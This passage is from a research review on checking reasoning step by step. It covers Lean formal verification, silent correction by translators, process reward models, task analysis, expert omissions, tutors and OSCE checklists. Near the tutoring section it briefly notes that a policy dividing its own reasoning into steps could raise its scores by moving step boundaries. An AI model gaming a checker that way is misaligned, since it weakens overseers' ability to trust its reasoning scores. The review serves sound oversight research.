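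Liu and colleagues therefore train a small neural network to score the whole sequence of results, rather than rejecting a solution whenever one step is unproved. They combine this score with that of an ordinary PRM. Used to choose among five Llama 3.1 solutions to each MATH500 problem, the formal results alone gave 55.1% accuracy, the PRM alone 58.1% and the combination 60.0%. These figures measure final answers, so they don't show how many wrong steps the formal check catches. The formal check takes roughly four to eight times as many model calls as a PRM.

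For LeanSide, experts judged 1,155 student steps as correct or wrong. Among the steps with faithful translations, the system rejected 40 of the 1,020 correct ones and 94 of the 95 wrong ones, so about 30% of the rejected steps were correct. This is a good result, but the researchers had given the prover lemmas for each question in the course. Students who used an unusual strategy, or didn't state the dimensions of a matrix, could still get an error message for a correct step. Of the 56 fully correct proofs, 11 got at least one error message.

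### When the translation corrects the mistake

A "proved" result can mislead too. LeanSide's translations changed the meaning of 2% of correct steps but 18% of wrong ones. For example, a student might leave out a transpose and so multiply matrices whose dimensions don't match. Lean rejects such a statement, so the translating model keeps revising it until Lean accepts it. This can correct the student's mistake, so the wrong step passes. The same thing would happen in the wage problem if the translator replaced −30n with −90n.

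Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, use "silent correction" to mean translating a false step into a true formal statement. They took 12,784 steps from correct ProcessBench solutions and had a language model make each one false. They then translated both versions into formal statements and tried to prove or refute them. If the false version can be proved, the translator has almost certainly changed its meaning. The opposite failure, where a valid step becomes a false statement, is "error induction".

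In one example, x satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and the altered step replaces the original's 45 with 51. The translator Kimina translated x as a real number in the original step but as a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise is impossible and Lean can derive the wrong conclusion from it.

All four specialised translators often corrected errors silently. Goedel, which introduced the fewest errors into valid steps, made the most silent corrections on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training translators to produce statements that Lean can prove. A translator can therefore look better on correct solutions while becoming worse at exposing mistakes. General models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer silent corrections, and these two were also more faithful overall than any specialised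 translator.

A person can catch some of these changes by reading the formal statement translated back into ordinary language. LeanSide shows students this translation for every step, and the model that writes it is not given the student's original. Students recognised 83% of the unfaithful translations, and in 11 revisions they found their own mistake by noticing that the system had corrected it.

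### Large steps and small ones

A large step leaves more to translate into formal language and more to prove. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model had to write out its reasoning on logic problems and then give a complete Lean proof. The proofs earned a reward in only 13.77% of cases on one test set and 4.35% on a harder one. Those that compiled usually consisted of a single tactic, such as `simp`, so they gave no information about the individual steps in the written reasoning.

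A small step is easier to prove but may not make sense on its own. Hu and colleagues give the example of a solution that includes the sentence "Make sure you see why this is the case", which contains nothing to prove. The same solution multiplies an equation by 7 before explaining why that is reversible, so the checker has to check the step without the justification. When the team edited 100 number theory solutions to remove such sentences and put the rest in order, the number that passed completely rose from 6 to 12.

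Written steps also leave out conditions that readers take for granted. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) notes that mathematicians rarely repeat what kind of object a symbol stands for, so a checker has to carry that information forward. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum", which is false if read literally, because the empty set is compact and a function on it has no maximum. A translator has to add that the set isn't empty, but if it adds too much, it may correct a real mistake that the check should have caught.

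Smaller steps also require more translations, each of which takes computation and could change a claim. Nor do they guarantee a useful explanation. Experts found that only 63% of LeanSide's error messages for individual steps reflected the student's actual mistake. The others missed it mainly because Lean had failed on a finer detail than the student was thinking about. One student found that a verified step was true only because both sides reduced to 0 = 0. In another case, the prover had used the final conclusion to prove a step leading to it.

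None of these experiments varied only the step size while translating the same solutions, so they can't identify a best size. ProofFlow's results support using a lemma with its own list of premises as the step. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) similarly divides each written proof in Euclid's geometry into segments that correspond to parts of the Lean proof.

Step size also doesn't have to be fixed in advance. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly breaks research proofs into smaller parts and either fills in the omitted steps or exposes them as gaps. The system found a gap in a published proof from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and confirmed the gap by computer.

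### Training a checker on formally verified steps

Formal verification can also help train a checker that doesn't translate steps into formal language. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang et al., 2025) introduces FoVer, which trains PRMs on reasoning that is formal from the start. Suppose the premises are "A implies B", "B implies C" and A. A model first derives B from A and "A implies B", which is valid. It then claims that C follows from B and "A implies B", which is invalid because that step needs "B implies C". Z3, an automatic logic solver, can label both steps without human annotators or rollouts.

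The training set has 40,000 steps, half of them wrong. Z3 labelled the steps in logic problems, and Isabelle labelled those in formal proofs about school word problems. The team then tested the PRMs on ordinary written solutions from ProcessBench, using each solution's steps up to the first error. Training raised the average AUROC from 0.674 to 0.773 for a model based on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.759 to 0.858 for one based on Qwen 2.5 7B. Training on formally labelled steps therefore made the models considerably better at recognising wrong steps in ordinary mathematics.

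The benefit was smaller when the PRMs had to choose among seven solutions. Average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems rose by 1.7 points with the Llama-based PRM and 1.4 with the Qwen-based one. Results on less similar tasks were mixed:

| Task | Change with Llama-based PRM | Change with Qwen-based PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | +7.8 points | No change |
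| Ordering events, tracking objects and sorting words | +6.0 points | +1.0 point |
| Questions from many subjects, without mathematics | −2.0 points | +2.4 points |

With a newer model, Qwen 3 4B, the average gain over five sets was only 0.7 points, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 1.6.

Formal training can also make a checker too strict. One problem asks for the whole number x for which x/7 lies between 3/5 and 7/9. The solution correctly finds that x is between 4.2 and 245/45, then rounds the upper limit from 5.444… to 5.44. The answer is 5 either way, but the trained PRM lowered the step's score from 1.00 to 0.68.

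## How finely do analysts of human expertise break a task down?

Industrial psychologists had to decide how finely to divide skilled work long before anyone divided a language model's reasoning into steps. In the 1950s, automation was replacing physical effort in factories with the mental work of monitoring and controlling machines. The usual way to study a job was to list the worker's movements and time them, which suited repetitive tasks but missed most of what made the new ones difficult. In 1967, Annett and Duncan described an alternative that became known as hierarchical task analysis. It was first used in training operators in the steel and petrochemical industries. Stanton (2006), in *Hierarchical task analysis*, reports that it had been in continuous use for more than 30 years in ergonomics, the study of how people work with equipment.

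### Goals, subgoals and plans

The analyst starts with what a task is meant to achieve and only then looks at what people do. Annett (2003), in *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, calls the basic unit an operation. For a cashier taking payment, its parts might be:

- a goal (the customer has paid the right amount)
- an input, meaning the circumstances that call for the operation (every item has a price)
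- an action (taking cash or a card)
- feedback showing whether the cashier has reached the goal (the till shows nothing owing)

Analysts can divide an operation into smaller ones, each with its own subgoal. The parts must not overlap, and together they must cover the whole operation. A plan sets out when to do each part. It may be a fixed sequence, a rule for choosing between actions, or an instruction to do several things at once.

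Annett's example is a supermarket checkout, which has five main operations. The cashier sets up the till at the start of a shift, deals with each customer's purchases, and closes the till at the end. The other two operations, cleaning the conveyor and calling a supervisor, happen only if there is a spillage or a problem. Only dealing with purchases divides further, into six parts. One of these, pricing the items, has four parts, and one of those, entering the price, has five, such as scanning a bar code or typing in the price by hand. The analysis is therefore one level deep in some places and four levels deep in another.

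Plans can go wrong even if every small operation is done correctly. Annett notes that people forget parts of long sequences, apply the wrong rule when they have to choose, and get distracted when they do several things at once. A cashier who types in a price correctly, but should have weighed the goods first, has made a mistake in the plan that someone watching only the typing wouldn't see.

### When to stop dividing

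An analyst could keep dividing the checkout task until it reached single finger movements. Annett and Duncan's stopping rule prevents this by comparing the chance that an operation fails, p, with the cost of failure, c. The analyst stops dividing an operation once

p × c

is acceptably low. If there are no records of failures, the analyst has to estimate both numbers.

The reason for concentrating on the worst operations comes from how errors combine. If the errors of different parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up, so the typical total error is

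√(a² + b² + …)

where a, b and so on are the typical errors of the parts. With two parts whose errors are 3 and 1, the total is about 3.2. Halving the larger error brings the total down to 1.8, while halving the smaller one only brings it down to 3.0.

Suppose an office must pay a worker under the terms of the wage problem, and an analyst will accept an expected loss of $1.50 per operation. All the numbers in this table are invented.

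| Operation | Chance of failure | Cost of failure | p × c | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Work out the amount due | 4.0% | $300 | $12.00 | Divide |
| 1.1 Count the days missed | 0.4% | $300 | $1.20 | Stop |
| 1.2 Apply the terms of the job | 3.2% | $300 | $9.60 | Divide |
| 1.2.1 Decide which days earn 60 dollars | 2.8% | $300 | $8.40 | Fix |
| 1.2.2 Decide what a missed day costs | 0.4% | $300 | $1.20 | Stop |
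| 1.3 Do the arithmetic | 0.4% | $300 | $1.20 | Stop |
| 2. Email the payslip | 5.0% | $2 | $0.10 | Stop |

Emailing the payslip fails more often than anything else in the table, but the analyst doesn't break it down further because a mistake costs so little. The other branch goes two levels deeper, to the specific fault that clerks sometimes pay for all 20 days. The analyst could propose a form with a separate box for days worked. If that cut the chance of failure to 0.3%, the expected loss on this operation would be 90 cents, and the analysis could stop.

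Applied mechanically, the rule can be satisfied just by splitting an operation into smaller parts. Dividing the first operation into ten equally risky parts would give each an expected loss of 1.20 dollars. All ten would pass, although the total would still be 12 dollars. Similarly, a checker that allows each step a fixed tolerance can pass small approximation errors that add up to a large one. In practice, Annett expects the analyst to stop after finding the source of error and a plausible remedy. The more basic rule is to stop when the analysis has provided the information it was meant to provide. AHRQ's *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, a guide from a US government health agency, likewise has analysts define the purpose before they collect any data.

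The right depth also depends on who does the task. A training course for complete beginners needs much more detail than a study of how experienced operators would cope with new equipment. Annett therefore criticises large organisations, such as the military, that use a fixed number of levels for everything, which gives some parts of the task too much detail and others too little.

Most of the rules for dividing AI reasoning, such as cutting at blank lines, also don't account for how serious a mistake would be. Farquhar and colleagues' advice to limit the damage one step can do is closer to the stopping rule. But the stopping rule is hard to apply to a new mathematical solution, because it requires an estimate of how often a step fails. An analyst can estimate this for a cashier who has priced items thousands of times, but there is no failure record for a line of a proof that a model has just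 written.

Many analysts don't state a stopping rule; Annett cites a survey in which only half the studies specified one. In another study, students learned the method and used it to analyse making a cup of tea or painting a door. They did poorly, especially at building the hierarchy, and better training only partly solved the problem. Researchers also rarely report whether performance improved after they fixed the faults an analysis identified, so the stopping rule's long use is better evidence that people find it practical than that it picks the best depth.

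### What experts leave out

An analyst usually learns about a task by asking people who are good at it, but those people may not know how they do it. Annett describes a case where even skilled operators were unclear about what they relied on to make an important decision. An experiment that blocked different sources of information showed that they were unconsciously listening to the machinery rather than looking at the product.

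Psychologists explain this by saying that skills become automatic. A learner follows instructions consciously, one at a time. After years of practice, the steps blend together and take little attention, which makes them faster but harder to describe. Cognitive task analysis is a group of methods for recovering the missing steps, especially decisions. The analyst studies documents, watches experts work and interviews them in detail, asking what they noticed, what else they could have done and how they chose.

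*Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues, 2008) measured how much three surgeons left out when they taught colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera. All three were known in their department as outstanding teachers. The researchers asked the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible, and filmed each one teaching junior doctors. They then interviewed the surgeons and used the answers to write a list of 26 essential steps and another of decisions. The table shows how much of each list the surgeons had covered while teaching.

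| Surgeon | Mentioned the step | Explained how to do it | Described the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The first two columns differ in step size. "Pass through the splenic flexure" (a sharp bend in the bowel) is a complete step for another surgeon, but a beginner needs to know how to do it.

These figures depend on which steps count as essential, and the researchers had no accepted list to compare with. They made their own list from interviews with the same three surgeons, and one person did all the analysis. A step that none of the surgeons remembered would be missing from the list too. Each surgeon was also filmed only once, so some decisions may have gone unmentioned because that patient didn't require them.

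A later study, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), examined how three experts taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut in the front of the neck that lets a patient breathe. Three other surgeons gave interviews for the reference list. On average, the teachers omitted 71% of the clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions, so they covered about 40% of the 46 items. In interviews, they described 44% of the items unprompted and 66% after prompting, which still left out about a third.

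Other studies found omissions of varying size:

- Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a temporary tube into a damaged artery in the leg. Surgeons who described it without help left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions.
- Yeung, McMillan and colleagues (2017), in *Developing Cognitive Task Analysis–based Educational Videos for Basic Surgical Skills*, studied simpler skills, such as stitching a wound, with three surgeons for each. The surgeons omitted an average of 27% to 40% of the steps, depending on the skill.
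- Feldon (2007), in *Experimental design and analysis strategies*, studied researchers as they designed experiments and evaluated the results. They left out at least 48% of the steps they had taken.

Clark and colleagues also report that cognitive task analysis gave a description about 70% more complete and accurate than unaided recall. But only one of the ten surgeons, chosen at random, was interviewed this way, so the result could partly reflect how well that surgeon explains things.

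Yeung and colleagues' results suggest another reason for caution, because all three surgeons shared only 30% to 48% of the steps. Some apparent omissions may be differences in technique, since surgeons have no reason to mention a step they don't take. But forgetting could also produce such a low overlap. If three people each left out a random third of the steps, all three would mention only about 30% of them.

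Interviewing several experts helps if they forget different things. In that example, only 4% of the steps would be missing from all three accounts. At the 73% omission rate for decisions in the cricothyrotomy study, 39% of decisions would be missing from all three. The real figure could be higher, because experts with similar training may have automated the same decisions.

The researchers Feldon studied are the closest of these groups to a system that reasons in words, because much of their work was thinking. In a second study, *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is*, Feldon (2010) found that researchers' explanations of their own problem-solving were largely inaccurate as well as incomplete, and that inaccurate statements were more common where the thinking was more abstract. *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education* warns that medical experts may also fill gaps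 in memory with faulty assumptions. An expert's account can therefore contain steps that never happened. Dividing the account more finely would not remove those steps or restore missing ones, just as dividing AI reasoning more finely can't restore a deleted step.

Recovering the missing steps takes time. Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours on their colonoscopy analysis, and cite an estimate of 30 to 35 hours for each hour of expertise.

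One randomised trial tested whether basing lessons on interviews with experts improves teaching. In *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) taught cricothyrotomy to 26 medical students and junior surgeons. Twelve had lessons and a practice guide based on interviews with six surgeons, and 14 had the usual lessons. Surgeons who didn't know which lessons each trainee had taken then scored them doing the procedure on a model. The group with interview-based lessons averaged 17.75 points out of 19 and the other group 15.14, a difference of about one standard deviation.

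That difference is large, but the practice guide and the scoring checklist came from the same interviews. Students who had practised with the guide would tend to do well on that checklist, whether or not the extra steps mattered for a patient. Their teacher was also one of the surgeons interviewed. On a written test of the procedure, the two groups didn't differ significantly.

### Do tutors work better with smaller steps?

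Computer tutors provide a more direct test of step size, because they can respond to a student's work at different levels of detail. VanLehn (2012), in *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning*, presents the results of his 2011 review of such experiments. It distinguishes three kinds of program:

- An answer-based tutor responds only to the final answer. It would tell both students in the wage problem that 18 is wrong.
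- A step-based tutor responds to each thing the student enters, such as a line of algebra or a point on a graph. It would mark the line with the slip or the misreading.
- A substep-based tutor also discusses the reasoning behind a step. It might ask the second student what the man earns on a day he misses.

People usually expected each increase in detail to help. A student who learns only that the answer is wrong has to search a long chain of reasoning for the mistake, and a shorter chain is easier to search.

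The review measures gains as effect sizes, the difference between two groups' average results divided by the standard deviation. If results follow a normal curve, an effect size of 0.76 puts the average tutored student ahead of 78% of untutored students, and 0.31 puts that student ahead of 62%. "Reliable" in the table means statistically significant.

| Comparison | Number of results | Average effect size | Share that were reliable |
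|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based tutor against no tutoring | 165 | 0.31 | 40% |
| Step-based tutor against no tutoring | 28 | 0.76 | 68% |
| Substep-based tutor against no tutoring | 26 | 0.40 | 54% |
| Human tutor against no tutoring | 10 | 0.79 | 80% |
| Step-based against answer-based | 2 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Substep-based against answer-based | 6 | 0.32 | 33% |
| Substep-based against step-based | 11 | 0.16 | 0% |
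| Human against step-based | 10 | 0.21 | 30% |
| Human against substep-based | 5 | −0.12 | 0% |

VanLehn concludes that the gains from finer-grained tutoring level off at the step. He calls this the interaction plateau: step-based tutors, substep-based tutors and human tutors are about equally effective, and all three are better than answer-based tutors.

The evidence for the levelling off is fairly good, because none of the 11 direct comparisons found a reliable advantage for substeps. A small advantage is still possible, since the average effect of 0.16 favours substeps and an experiment with 30 students in each group would need an effect of about 0.5 to reach significance. At least one other experiment found a benefit from replacing a database design tutor's hints with dialogues adapted to the student.

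The evidence for the gain from answers to steps is weaker than the table suggests. Only two results compare answer-based and step-based tutors directly. The rest compare each kind with no tutoring, using different students, subjects and tests. Such indirect comparisons can mislead. They make substeps look much worse than steps (0.40 against 0.76), while the direct comparisons put substeps slightly ahead. For answers and steps, however, step-based tutors come out ahead in both, by 0.45 in the indirect comparison and 0.40 in the direct one.

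These experiments measured how much students learned, not how many of their mistakes the tutor caught. A student told that a line is wrong can often work out why, so more detail from the tutor may add little. A PRM has to judge a solution without a student's help, so the plateau is not evidence that it would stop improving at the same step size.

The tutors also had expected steps to compare with the student's, because experts had solved each problem in advance. A checker of open-ended reasoning lacks this advantage. VanLehn notes that a tutor can check an essay on why the sky is blue, but on why the blues are popular it could help only with the mechanics of the writing, since nobody can anticipate the steps of the argument. According to LearnLab's *Interaction plateau*, the instruction or ordinary convention also determines what counts as a step, which is often one blank in a form. Students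 therefore can't raise their scores by moving the step boundaries, as a policy that divides its own reasoning into steps can.

### Detailed checklists and overall ratings

Medical schools have compared fine and coarse judgements of the same performance. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates do a short task at each of a series of stations, such as interviewing an actor playing a patient. The examiner either ticks off items on a checklist or gives global ratings, which are broader judgements of how well the candidate did.

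Regehr and colleagues compared checklists with global ratings in 1998, in an examination that also included independent evaluations of operative outcomes. Experts' global ratings were more consistent from station to station than checklist scores, and corresponded better to candidates' level of training and to the other measures of performance. Giving examiners a checklist as well didn't make their global ratings any more reliable or valid. Global ratings made with and without a checklist together accounted for about 73% of the variation in level of training, not significantly more than either kind did alone.

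Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) reached the conclusion in their title, *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*. In a follow-up, *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) filmed 14 medical students, 14 family practice residents and 14 family physicians to see how their interviews differed. They started from the observation that experts approach an interview differently from novices, and that the usual scoring didn't account for this.

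Suppose a checklist for chest pain has 20 questions. A careful student asks all 20 and scores 100%. An experienced doctor asks five of them, hears an answer that points to one diagnosis, and asks six follow-up questions, three of which are on the list. The doctor scores 8 out of 20, or 40%, even if the diagnosis is right. An expert giving a global rating can recognise that the other 12 questions had become unnecessary. A less experienced examiner might not, so these results support global ratings only when the examiner is also an expert.

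Experts may also need fewer steps in physical tasks. *Analysis of the Structure of Surgical Activity* (Vedula, Malpani and colleagues, 2016) divided 135 surgical knots by 18 surgeons into manoeuvres, and the manoeuvres into smaller gestures. Experts used fewer gestures than novices. This very fine division separated the two groups because the researchers counted what each surgeon did, rather than comparing it with a list of what a surgeon ought to do. The problem in the chest pain example therefore lies more in requiring every item than in the size of the items.

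Checklists also did better in later results from internal medicine. Researchers analysed three rounds of a nine-station OSCE taken by residents in their first four years of training. Checklist scores and ratings rose equally with training at 13 of the 27 stations, and ratings rose while checklist scores didn't at only one. But the candidates were all still in training, so the results don't show how experienced physicians would score, who have had more time to learn which questions they can skip.

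These checklists also treat omissions differently from a PRM, which limits what they can show about AI oversight. Someone other than the candidate writes the checklist before the examination, so a candidate who skips an item loses a mark even if they had a good reason to skip it. A PRM scores the steps that the policy has written, so it may not penalize an omission unless the omission makes a later step look wrong.
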